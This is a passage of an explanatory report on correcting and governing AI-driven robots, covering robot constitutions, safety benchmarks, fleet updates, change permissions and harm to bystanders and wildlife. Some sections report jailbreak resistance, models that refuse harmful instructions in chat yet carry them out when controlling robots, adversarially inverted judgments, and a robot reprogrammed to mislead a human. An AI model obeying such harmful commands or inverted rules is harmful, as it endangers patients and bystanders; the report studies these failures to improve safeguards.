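The last row is the most relevant to adjustability, because the researchers were trying to correct one recurring mistake. They laid the shirt out in a way that often led the earlier model to fold it wrongly. With a limit of 200 seconds per attempt, the 1,200 attempts took at most 67 hours of robot time, which is practical for laundry. A hospital couldn't let a robot practise lifting patients 1,200 times and fail on some of them, so it would need dummies or simulations, and the result might not carry over to people.

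The method labels every human correction "positive", whatever the second network calculates. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts it for humanoids that work in shops, does the same. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but tired or distracted supervisors don't always do so. If a wrong answer like the one the Waymo agent gave about the school bus became a "positive" training example, it could affect many cars.

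Both projects make such errors easier to repair. In each round, they retrain from the original general model using the data collected so far, instead of continuing from the last round's model. Amin and colleagues found that this helped prevent the model from drifting over several rounds. It also lets engineers delete a bad correction and train again without it, though they would also have to look for later recordings that the flawed model produced.

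### Robot constitutions

Engineers can also change a robot's behaviour by giving its model written rules, sometimes called a robot constitution. The rules are part of the text the model receives, so a new one takes effect at once and applies to every task. Hospital staff can read the rules, unlike the model's weights.

Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are the best-known rules for robots, but they are too general to settle most practical cases. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), from the team behind Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, instead uses AI models to derive rules from examples of undesirable situations and then amend those rules.

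In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) applied this approach to science fiction. They asked a language model to recall moments from 824 films, novels and other works in which a robot or AI made an important decision. For each moment, the model wrote a question, the original decision, and better and worse alternatives. It also wrote over 13,000 rules that would have prevented the bad decisions.

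Another program assembled these rules into constitutions and repeatedly prompted the model to find ethical problems in each rule and amend it. One rule, derived from the play *R.U.R.*, allowed a robot to use violence against humans in "immediate self-defense". An amendment forbade self-defence that posed any risk to a human.

Three people judged 264 possible answers to 51 questions, and Sermanet and colleagues focused on the 189 answers on which all three agreed. The model Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged the same answers. In an adversarial version, the researchers told it to swap good and bad. The table shows how often its judgments matched the people's.

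| Rules given to the model | Normal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| One line: do what is best for humanity | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, amended once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

People agreed with the choices that robots and AIs made in the original stories only 21.2% of the time. This low rate reflects what makes a good plot more than how real machines behave.

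The rules probably helped less than the table suggests. The model was asked whether an answer was desirable when it had no constitution, and whether the answer broke the rules when it had one. Sermanet and colleagues consider the second question easier. Swapping good and bad also directly reverses the meaning of "desirable" but barely affects a rule such as "do not leave the fenced area", which explains much of the difference in the adversarial column.

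Amending the Three Laws led to nine more correct answers out of 189 in the normal test, but made the model much easier to mislead in the adversarial one. A hospital that ran only the normal test would have seen only an improvement. The most robust constitution is about 309,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. Few people would read all of it, and Sermanet and colleagues note that including so much text slows the model down. They also say that people must review any constitution before a robot uses it, and that theirs are for research only.

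### From rules in text to safe movements

Choosing the right answer in a quiz doesn't show that a robot will move safely. Later versions of the ASIMOV benchmark have come closer to testing this. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that ASIMOV-2.0 added scenarios based on real injuries, generated videos and the physical limits of particular robots. The benchmark's own paper, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), found that models had trouble staying within the robots' physical limits and that smaller, faster models were usually less accurate. A robot that must react quickly may therefore have to use a less accurate model.

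In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that, according to Parada's announcement, tests whether a robot's planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when uncertain. The announcement gives no scores. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient, because passing it doesn't establish what a particular robot is allowed to do at a particular site. The hospital would still need to set its own zones and permitted tasks.

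The newest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out on 10 November 2026 and tests how well a model resists "jailbreaks", which are attempts to make it break its rules. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the time. That is a strong result, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

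Other tests have produced much worse results, even with plainly harmful instructions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites an experiment in simulation in which seven leading models refused 73% of harmful robot instructions when they answered in text, 25% when they wrote a program for the robot, and 18–19% when they commanded its movements directly. *SayDo* (2026) cites a report of models that refused a harmful instruction in chat but obeyed it when they controlled a robot. One possible reason is that developers have mostly trained models to refuse in conversation.

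The pattern also appeared on real machines. In September 2026, the RoboHarm benchmark gave three models control of two-armed robots and asked them to do five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. The number of refusals doesn't measure how much harm the robots could have done, because a model that doesn't refuse may still fail to complete the task. But the results show that a hospital can't check a constitution by chatting with the model. It has to test the rules with the model controlling the robot, and keep limits on speed and force that don't depend on the model's judgment.

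### Updating a whole fleet

After retraining a model or rewriting its rules, a manufacturer can send the new version to every robot it has sold. One update can fix a fault in all of them overnight, but it can also introduce a new fault in all of them, as happened before Waymo's school-bus recall.

Before releasing an update, engineers should repeat the tests that the old version passed, including tests of skills they didn't mean to change. Amin and colleagues' box-assembling robot completed fewer boxes per hour after the first round of training and improved only after the second. Tests should also count dangerous behaviour separately from success, because an update could increase both. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes one set of simulations in which models that succeeded at over 90% of tabletop tasks still behaved unsafely in 18–28% of runs.

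Rare faults will get through these tests, so manufacturers can release an update in stages. Suppose a company has 1,000 hospital robots that each make 20 trips a day, and its update causes one dangerous error per 10,000 trips. The table shows what happens in two weeks if different numbers of robots have the update.

| Robots with the update | Trips in two weeks | Average number of dangerous errors | Probability of seeing none |
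|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,800 | 0.28 | 76% |
| 100 | 28,000 | 2.8 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 280,000 | 28 | Practically zero |

A trial with ten robots would probably miss the fault. With 100 robots, the company would very likely notice the fault after about three errors instead of 28, if somebody recognises and reports them. The company should also choose robots in different kinds of hospitals, because ten robots in one new building may never meet the conditions that cause the fault.

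If the fault appears, the company can return the robots to the previous version, which engineers call a rollback. Each robot needs to keep a copy of that version and switch to it only in a safe state, not halfway through lifting a patient. A rollback also brings back any fault the update was meant to fix. For an urgent safety fix, the company has to weigh the harm from waiting against the risk of a new fault. It can sometimes avoid this choice by restricting the robots' settings until it has tested the fix.

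Hospitals depend on the manufacturer for most changes to how a robot behaves. If the company closes or stops supporting the robot, a technician can still change the settings but probably can't retrain the model, even if the company had a legal duty to keep the robot correctable.

### Turning an ethical robot into a harmful one

Anyone who can correct a robot's behaviour can also make it worse. Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) with a kind of robot Winfield had proposed earlier, which simulates the consequences of its possible actions before choosing one.

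The experiment used two small humanoid robots, one of which played a human. The "human" had to choose between two positions on the floor that served as buttons, one right and one wrong. It didn't know which was right, but the other robot, its assistant, did. About once a second, the assistant worked out which button the human was approaching and considered five actions: going to either button, pointing at either button, or doing nothing. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action and gave each robot a score between 0 and 1. The score was close to 0 if that robot would end up at the wrong button and close to 1 if it would end up far from it.

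In three experiments, Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that combined these scores:

| Version | Value of an action | If the human approaches the right button | If the human approaches the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Does nothing | Points to the right button |
| Competitive | The robot's own score | Goes to the right button itself | Goes to the right button itself |
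| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

Suppose the human is approaching the wrong button. If the assistant does nothing, the human's score will be about 0.08. If it points to the right button, the score will be about 1. The ethical version chooses the higher score, so it points. The aggressive version makes equally accurate predictions but uses them to make the human lose. It reverses the sign of each score, and because −0.08 is higher than −1, it does nothing.

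In these simple experiments, the "human" always followed the assistant's advice, which real people wouldn't do for long if it kept costing them money. The researchers also had full access to the code, so they didn't show that an outsider could make the change. The experiments did show that a robot that can predict what will hurt people can also use those predictions to hurt them. A robot that can't make such predictions could still injure someone, but would be worse at deceiving them.

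Modern models don't have one line of code that defines what is good, but changing their instructions can have a similar effect to editing such a line. Sermanet and colleagues showed this by telling Gemini to swap good and bad. Sermanet and colleagues also note that language-model robots already on the market can behave unsafely when someone compromises them. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that a malicious instruction can spread from one robot to others that share its instructions.

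Vanderelst and Winfield consider a technical defence in which a robot must confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shuts down if the check fails. They doubt that this would stop a determined hacker or an unethical designer, and conclude that preventing misuse requires legislation. The server could still catch careless changes and less skilled attackers. However, if robots shut down as soon as a check failed, a server fault could stop every robot in the hospital, including one holding a patient. After a failed check, the robots should instead finish or safely abandon their current task and refuse new ones.

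### Who may change what

A hospital could prevent most unauthorised changes by letting nobody change anything, but then nobody could correct the robot either. A better approach is to require more authority for changes that last longer or affect more robots. For the hospital robot, the permissions might look like this:

| Change | Who may make it | Check before it takes effect | How long it lasts |
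|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the robot | Anyone | None | Until staff restart it |
| Correcting it during a task | The patient or nurse it is helping | None, but the robot stays within its fixed limits | Until the task ends |
| Tightening a setting | A technician or the nurse in charge | None | Until it expires or staff remove it |
| Loosening a setting | A technician | Approval by a second person | Until it expires or staff remove it |
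| Changing the written rules | The hospital and manufacturer together | Tests on the robot, including adversarial ones | Until the next revision |
| Retraining or updating the model | The manufacturer, with the hospital's consent | Tests of old and new skills, then staged release | Until the next version |

Corrections during a task are hard to restrict, because anyone nearby can push the robot's arm or speak to it. A visitor who bumps into the robot may not mean to teach it anything. If corrections expire when the task ends, one bad push can't affect the next patient. Engineers should add corrections to the training data only after someone has reviewed them.

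Tightening a setting should be easier than loosening one, since a needless speed limit usually only causes delays. But closing a corridor, for example, could send the cart through a busier one, so the software should show the technician the new route before applying the change. The hospital should give each person their own account for remote access instead of a shared password, and robots should accept only updates they can verify came from the manufacturer.

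Permissions don't help if an authorised person makes a mistake or acts in bad faith, so the hospital also needs a record of every change. It should show who made the change, when and why, the old and new values, who approved it and which tests the robot passed. For each task, the robot should record which model, written rules and settings it used, and any corrections people made. If the robot hits a visitor, investigators can check whether somebody had raised the speed limit, whether the model was new, or whether a nurse had told the robot to hurry.

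No one whose changes appear in the log, including the manufacturer, should be able to edit it. The log also creates a privacy problem, because a recording of a bedside correction may show a patient. The hospital could keep the list of changes for the robot's whole working life but delete routine video after a few weeks. It could keep video longer if there has been an accident, or if engineers need it for training and the patient agrees.

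## What robots do to bystanders

A visitor on crutches who meets a delivery robot in a hospital corridor has less protection from it than anyone else there. The visitor never agreed to the robot's presence, doesn't know how it behaves, can't control it, and may gain nothing from its delivery. The hospital, by contrast, chose to buy the robot, the nurse trained with it, and the technician can stop it.

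The usual reasons for leaving people to look after themselves don't apply to bystanders. A pedestrian who distrusts robotaxis can't avoid them by taking the bus, as a passenger could. A worker who steps too close to a factory robot may have ignored their training, but a visitor never had any. Companies also have less reason to listen to bystanders than to customers, who can cancel their orders.

### How hard a robot may touch someone

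Factories have traditionally fenced off robots to protect people. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) describes how European machinery law is moving from isolating dangerous machines to protecting the spaces that people and robots share. Without a fence, someone has to set a limit on how much force a robot may use when it touches a person.

The best-known limits on how hard a robot may press on or hit a person come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016 for robot arms in shared workspaces. For the pressure limits, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each place began to hurt. The force limits came from a review of earlier studies. A robot may press on an adult's chest with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram object, and may briefly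 bump it with twice that force. Under the specification, designers should prevent contact with the head wherever they reasonably can.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the body as a spring. Suppose a robot of mass m₁ hits a body part of mass m₂ and stiffness k at speed v. The energy of the collision, ½μv², compresses the spring until it stores the same amount, F²/(2k). The peak force is therefore

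F = v × √(μk), where μ = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

For the chest, the specification gives a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If the hospital's two-armed robot weighs 120 kilograms, μ is 30 kilograms. Multiplying μ by the stiffness gives 750,000, whose square root is about 866. At one metre a second, the robot would hit a visitor's chest with about 866 newtons, about three times the limit of 280, so it would have to slow to about 0.32 metres a second. Padding as stiff as the chest would halve the combined stiffness and raise the permitted speed to about 0.46 metres a second.

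These limits suit the healthy working adults ISO wrote them for, but they leave out many of the people in a hospital. A push that only hurts a 30-year-old may break the rib of an 85-year-old with brittle bones. A child's face is at about the height of an adult's stomach, so an arm that designers expect to brush against an adult's clothes could hit a child in the eye. The limits also cover only the contact itself, so a nudge well within them could still make the visitor on crutches fall and break a hip.

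### Robotaxis and pedestrians

Robotaxis have by far the best data on harm to bystanders, although most of it concerns one company, Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Per mile, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than human drivers did.

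Such comparisons are difficult mainly because Waymo has had to report even trivial contacts, while people often don't report real crashes. Waymo's researchers therefore added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human figures. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead filtered the reports that companies had filed on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash, with at least two of the three researchers having to agree. Of 736 crashes, 159 met this test or might have.

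Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. Teoh and colleagues compared them with human drivers' police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding motorways, and found that Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The third column of this table uses the study's rates to calculate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate (95% confidence interval) |
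|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Running into the back of another vehicle | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

The result for all crashes is strong, but too few crashes involved people outside vehicles to support firm conclusions about them. If Waymo's cars were as likely as human drivers to hit a pedestrian, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing at most one such crash.

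Waymo has since published figures for 270 million miles, up to the end of June 2026. At the rate in the table, human drivers would have about 23 pedestrian crashes over that distance, enough to reveal a large difference. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. The pedestrian figure is consistent with the range that Teoh and colleagues found, but the cyclist figure is better than the most favourable end of their range for cyclists. The two analyses don't directly contradict each other, because they cover different periods and Waymo counts only crashes that caused injury. Still, the evidence of a benefit to cyclists comes mainly from Waymo's own analysis.

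About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which lowers the injury rate without any better driving because fewer people were inside to injure. This matters less for pedestrians than for passengers, since a pedestrian is just as exposed whether or not the car has a passenger. But robotaxis, including empty ones, could increase traffic, as Teoh and colleagues point out. If the number of miles grows as fast as the risk per mile falls, pedestrians will be no safer overall.

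Crash counts also leave out many encounters that matter to pedestrians. Across all the companies, 39 of the 736 crashes involved contact with a pedestrian, and Teoh and colleagues judged 33 of those too minor for a police report. The robotaxi was the striking vehicle in only three of the 20 more serious crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected road users.

Outsiders can calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Pedestrians in a city with several robotaxi firms therefore have good evidence about how often Waymo's cars crash, but not the other firms' cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all driverless operators, which doesn't require mileage. This can show, for example,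 that collisions at junctions make up a smaller share of robotaxis' crashes than of human drivers', but not whether a company crashes more often than people do.

### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite direction. The girl got out of the last one, ran between it and the large SUV in front, and crossed into the Waymo's path. The car, which was travelling at 17 miles an hour, braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost immediately. She got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

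Waymo says its robotaxi braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit the child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. If so, the braking removed almost 90% of the car's kinetic energy and may have spared her a serious injury. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that the company thinks the car performed exactly as planned.

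That leaves the plan itself to examine. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The limit where it hit her was 25 miles an hour, so 17 was legal, but a 15-mile-an-hour zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

Without those two extra miles an hour, the car might not have hit her. Braking with a given force over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 reduces it by 289 − 36 = 253, and the square of 15 is only 225. A car that started at 15 miles an hour and braked equally hard over the same distance would therefore have stopped just before reaching her. This calculation relies on Waymo's figure and assumes that she would have appeared at the same distance from the car. It doesn't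 show that a human driver would have done better, since plenty of parents drive past schools at more than 15. But it suggests that a car can drive more safely than the average driver and still hit someone whom a modest precaution would have protected.

Live supervision could not have helped, because she ran out too quickly for a remote supervisor to react. The NTSB reports that a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services after the impact and later directed the car to the kerb. NHTSA is also investigating Waymo's response to the impact.

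### Pavement robots and access

A robot can harm people without touching them if it takes up space that they need. Delivery robots on pavements are usually about the size of a large cool box. Most people can step around one, but someone in a wheelchair often can't, especially if the robot is standing on a kerb ramp, the short slope between pavement and road. Blind people can find fixed obstacles such as lamp posts with a white cane, but a quiet robot can move into a space that they have just checked.

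In 2019, a University of Pittsburgh student who uses a wheelchair was crossing a busy road when she found a Starship delivery robot on the ramp she needed. She could not get off the road, and the traffic lights were about to change. The university then paused the robots. The robot had apparently been waiting for a chance to cross. Stopping there was safe for the robot and the drivers but not for her. Its designers could have had it wait beside the ramp if they had thought of wheelchair users when they chose where it should stop.

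Such conflicts have continued as fleets have grown. In September 2025, a widely shared video from West Hollywood showed a delivery robot moving across the path of a man on a mobility scooter and stopping, so they collided. Later that year, Chicago residents petitioned the city to suspend its delivery robot trial until it released information about safety and accessibility. Individual incidents and petitions don't show how often robots block people. Crash databases won't either, because they omit cases where a wheelchair user has to turn back but nobody crashes. Cities could ask companies to record every time a robot stops within, say, a metre of a person using a wheelchair or cane, and for how long.

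Some cities have restricted the robots without waiting for such data. In 2017, San Francisco limited each company to three robots and the whole city to nine, kept them to areas with few pedestrians, and required a human within 30 feet. Toronto banned them from its pavements in 2021, after disability advocates raised concerns. A ban gives wheelchair users the clearest protection, but it also stops deliveries that some of them might want. Disabled people can also benefit from robots. Waymo's page of crash figures quotes an officer of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas, who welcomes robotaxis because they give blind riders more independence.

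### Emergency crews

A robot can affect bystanders who never see it, such as a patient several streets away whose ambulance it delays. By August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had recorded 55 incidents that year in which robotaxis interfered with its work. In some of them, the cars blocked fire stations or drove through caution tape. The count doesn't measure how many patients were harmed, but crews lose time for the emergency when they have to deal with a stationary car.

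Smith argues that the public emergency services of San Francisco, Austin and similar cities are in effect paying part of the robotaxi companies' costs. Their crews spend time learning to deal with the cars, moving them and reporting faults, while the companies collect the fares. The companies could repay some of this by funding the crews' training and paying for their time. Payment would not help a patient whose ambulance is blocked by a robotaxi, so crews also need a quick way to move the car themselves.

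Smith has also long proposed a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the safe stop that the Cruise taxi was attempting when it pulled over. If a car awaiting remote help pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4. A company then could not advertise full responsibility for the driving while relying on other road users to work around its stopped cars. Smith also wants local officials involved in emergency planning, because they are often among the best informed people in the field but also among the least able to change anything.

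### Cameras and remote viewers

A supervisor needs to see what the robot sees, so better supervision can mean less privacy. This is most awkward at home. When the robotics company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, it said its staff could remotely operate the robot for chores it hadn't yet learned. The owner would have to approve each session, and could have people blurred in the picture and mark rooms as off limits.

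These protections help the owner, who has read the terms and has the app. The owner's teenage daughter, a cleaner and a dinner guest are also on camera, and none of them approved anything. The guest can go home, but the cleaner may lose a day's pay by refusing, and the daughter can't easily leave because she lives there. Blurring hides faces, but a remote operator may still hear a private conversation or recognise someone by their voice.

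In 2022, *MIT Technology Review* reported that images from development versions of iRobot's Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, had ended up in private groups on social media. One showed a woman on a toilet. Workers who labelled the images for training had shared them. iRobot said that the people who had the test machines had agreed to the recording. But even if everyone who signed understood the agreement, one member of a household can't consent for the others, and some of the images showed a child.

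People may also not realise that a robot is watching. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that a robot may close its "eyes" while cameras elsewhere on its body keep recording, which would mislead a guest who relies on the eyes. A physical shutter over every camera would be a more reliable signal, as would a light that comes on whenever a person is viewing remotely and that software can't switch off.

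Guests and household members can refuse a remote session only if the robot gives them an option other than leaving. Anyone in the room should be able to end the session by voice or button, without the owner's account. The robot could then finish the chore by itself, wait, or go to its charger. This rule would be harder to apply in a hospital, where a supervisor may need video to keep a patient from falling. The hospital could show the technician outlines of people instead of video during routine trips, and switch to video when the robot reports a problem.

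### Fear and pressure

In August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell over on a pedestrian crossing in San Francisco, and a Waymo car stopped within 13 feet of her. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that her father thought the car had nearly run her over, while Waymo says it would not have hit her. Both may be right given what they knew. Waymo could check the car's logs, but the father had to judge from the pavement whether the car had detected his daughter, with no driver to make eye contact with. The incident frightened him badly, but because the car didn't hit anyone, it doesn't count against Waymo in a crash rate.

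Research on social robots helps explain why a machine can intimidate people without touching them. Berzuk and colleagues review experiments in which people reacted more strongly to a robot in the same room than to a live video of it, possibly because it seemed larger in person, much as people respond differently to someone tall. People also complied more with requests from physical robots than from characters on a screen. People attribute intentions even to a moving stick, so telling visitors that a robot has no feelings about them may not calm them when it rolls towards them.

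Most of this work concerns users. HRI Value Compass' *Agency*, which collects research on what people want from robots, reports that participants in care studies rejected any physical restraint by a robot but accepted repeated reminders. Some worried about robots becoming "bossy". Bystanders have more reason than users to object to bossiness, since a user may have asked for the reminders. It seems acceptable for the hospital robot to ask the visitor once to let it pass. But if it keeps edging forward until the visitor moves, it is using its weight to pressure them, even if it never touches them.

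However, designers have a reason to build robots that do this. A robot that always gives way may never get through a busy corridor, and its deliveries will be late. Sárosi found that most research on humanoid safety concerns physical safety and much less concerns social and ethical questions, although perceived safety affects whether people accept the robots. A hospital could test the trade-off by asking visitors how the robot made them feel and comparing their answers with the delivery times. An extra 20 seconds per trip would be worth it if it stopped visitors from pressing themselves against the wall.

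### Risk without consent

Asking bystanders for permission rarely works in public. A delivery robot may pass thousands of people a day, and if each had a veto, one refusal would end the service. A sign at a hospital entrance can tell visitors that robots are in use, but someone whose mother is on the ward can't choose to visit a different hospital. Consent also requires understanding, and Berzuk and colleagues doubt that even well-informed users can always resist the social pull of a lifelike robot. A bystander usually knows less than a user and has had no time to prepare.

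People already impose risks on each other without consent, as drivers do on pedestrians, and a rule that required everyone's agreement would forbid almost all traffic and building work. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed instead that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The legal scholar George Fletcher emphasized reciprocity. Two drivers impose similar risks on each other, so neither has much to complain about, but someone who imposes a much greater risk than they face in return owes compensation for the harm. Pedestrians pose no threat to an empty robotaxi, so by Fletcher's standard the company should compensate any pedestrian its car injures, even if the car drove well.

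The case for robotaxis is fairly good by Hansson's test. A pedestrian who never rides in one already shares the road with human drivers. If a robotaxi replaces a human-driven trip and is less likely to hit her, she benefits even though she never chose the system. The evidence suggests that Waymo's robotaxis do reduce this risk, but it is less certain for pedestrians than for crashes in general, and it is weak evidence about other companies.

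Being better than human drivers may be too low a standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls that standard better than nothing but "unlivable". Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a vehicle safe, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Keeping robotaxis off the road would leave pedestrians with those drivers, so this objection is a weak reason for a ban. But it is a strong reason to require easy precautions, such as slower driving near schools, even from a company that already beats the average. A public benefit can justify the risk that remains after reasonable precautions, but not risk that a company could easily have removed.

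The same argument is weaker for pavement robots, because pavements had few vehicles before the robots arrived. Pedestrians may be safer overall if a robot replaces a delivery by car, but one that replaces a courier on foot adds an obstacle for wheelchair users to make other people's deliveries cheaper. That is hard to describe as a system that works to wheelchair users' advantage. Cities could ask companies which kind of trip their robots replace before deciding how many to allow.

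Public benefit is an even weaker reason for filming a dinner guest, because the owner gets the clean kitchen and can ask the guest's permission in a few seconds. Robot owners should have to ask the people affected when they can easily do so.

### Protecting bystanders

Since most bystanders can't refuse a robot's presence, they should at least be able to predict what it will do, stop it and reach somebody responsible for it. Prediction is the easiest of these to improve. A robot can show its next turn with a light on the floor or slow down visibly well before it reaches someone. Berzuk and colleagues mention robots that hesitate before taking a plate from a restaurant table, to give people time to react. Robots need to signal with both light and sound so that deaf and blind people can follow them. Designers should also ensure that a robot signals it will give way to a person only if it has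 detected them.

Robots have to detect the people at greatest risk reliably, not just people on average. Suppose a robot detects 99.9% of people who walk but only 98% of people in wheelchairs, and one in a hundred people it meets uses a wheelchair. Its overall detection rate is 99.88%, even though it misses wheelchair users 20 times as often as people who walk. Developers should report separate results for wheelchair users, people with canes or crutches, and small children, and test with enough people in each group to measure the differences.

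A stop button that anyone can press is a good idea for a slow robot in a corridor or on a pavement. Pranksters will sometimes press it, but the delay is short. The robot could stop on a kerb ramp, so after halting it should move aside if the way is clear, and call its supervisor. On the outside of a robotaxi, such a button would let a stranger trap a passenger. Police and fire crews could instead have a secure way to move the car, and everyone else could have a telephone number to call.

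The phone number is useful only if someone answers while the robot is still in the way. It should be on the casing in large print and raised lettering, along with the robot's identification number. People who can't use a phone should be able to talk through the robot's speaker. The company should keep some staff free for these calls. During the San Francisco blackout, remote agents fell behind on requests from the cars, and bystanders' calls would have taken up more of those agents' time.

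Limits on what a robot does at certain places and times protect even people who never notice it. The hospital can keep its robot out of the main corridor during visiting hours, and a robotaxi company can make its cars drive more slowly around schools at drop-off time, even if the posted limit is higher. A wheelchair 70 centimetres wide and a robot 60 centimetres wide can just pass each other on a 1.5-metre pavement, but not where a rubbish bin takes up part of it. A city could require companies to keep their robots off pavements with less than perhaps two metres of clear width.

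How well bystanders are protected depends on whose interests the supervisor serves. If the company pays its technicians by the number of completed deliveries, a technician with two requests has a reason to free the robot with the late meal before the one that is blocking a wheelchair user. The company should instead have technicians first help people who are in danger or difficulty, whether or not they are customers, and let technicians suspend the service without asking a manager. Its duty to these people should continue after the robot has moved on. Bystanders should be able to expect a supervisor to call the emergency services when needed, as the agent in Michigan did for a child. The child's family should also be able to find out why the car was going at 17 miles an hour.

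## What robots do to the wider environment

A hedgehog on a lawn has even less protection from a robot than a visitor in a hospital corridor has. It can't stop the robot or complain to the company, and the robot's owner is often asleep when the robot encounters it. Robots also affect the environment less directly, through the electricity, chemicals and materials they use. Changing a setting prevents some of this harm, but much of it depends on what designers and buyers decide before the robot starts work.

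### Robotic mowers and hedgehogs

Robotic mowers are quiet, so many owners run them at night, when hedgehogs look for food on the same lawns. Many of these mowers follow simple programmed rules and aren't strictly AI-powered robots, although some newer ones use trained image recognition. Hedgehog numbers are falling in several European countries, partly because of traffic and habitat loss.

In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) ran 18 models of robotic lawn mower into hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. They tested each model on four animals, from a juvenile under 200 grams to a large adult, in three positions each, for a total of 216 tests with 70 hedgehogs. Every mower had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and none detected the smallest juveniles, though most of these juveniles fitted under the blades. Some mowers nudged the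 animal and turned away, while others drove over it and caused injuries ranging from small punctures to amputated legs and, once, a partial decapitation.

| Feature of the mower | Tests in which the blades injured the hedgehog |
|---|---|
| Fixed blades | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| Pivoting blades | 18 of 130 (14%) |
| Skid plate | 1 of 38 (3%) |
| No skid plate | 44 of 142 (31%) |

These figures leave out 36 tests in which a small juvenile passed under the mower without visible injury. Pivoting blades fold away when they hit something harder than grass, and a skid plate shields them. But blade type alone doesn't determine whether a mower injures hedgehogs. Among models with pivoting blades, one Honda injured the hedgehog in eight of nine tests, while one Gardena injured it in none of ten.

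Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) ran a second round of tests on 19 models, reported in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, and found that no technical feature significantly changed the risk of injury. Their analysis was stricter because it accounted for the tendency of repeated tests of one mower to give similar results. But only two of the models had fixed blades, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference between blade types. Models clearly differ in risk, and a buyer would do better to look for tests of a specific model than to choose by its blades.

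Rasmussen and colleagues propose such a test, with 60 collisions with each of two sizes of dummy hedgehog. A mower would earn a "safe" label only if it never drove over a dummy. Even then, by the 3/n rule for error-free trials, it might run over up to 5% of hedgehogs of either size.

*Facing Danger* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023) reports how 50 live hedgehogs reacted to an approaching mower, which had no blades and was stopped a short distance away. They reacted in seven ways. Some ran away, while many stood still with their heads tucked in, a posture that protects them less well from a mower than from a fox. They were generally more cautious the second time they encountered the mower.

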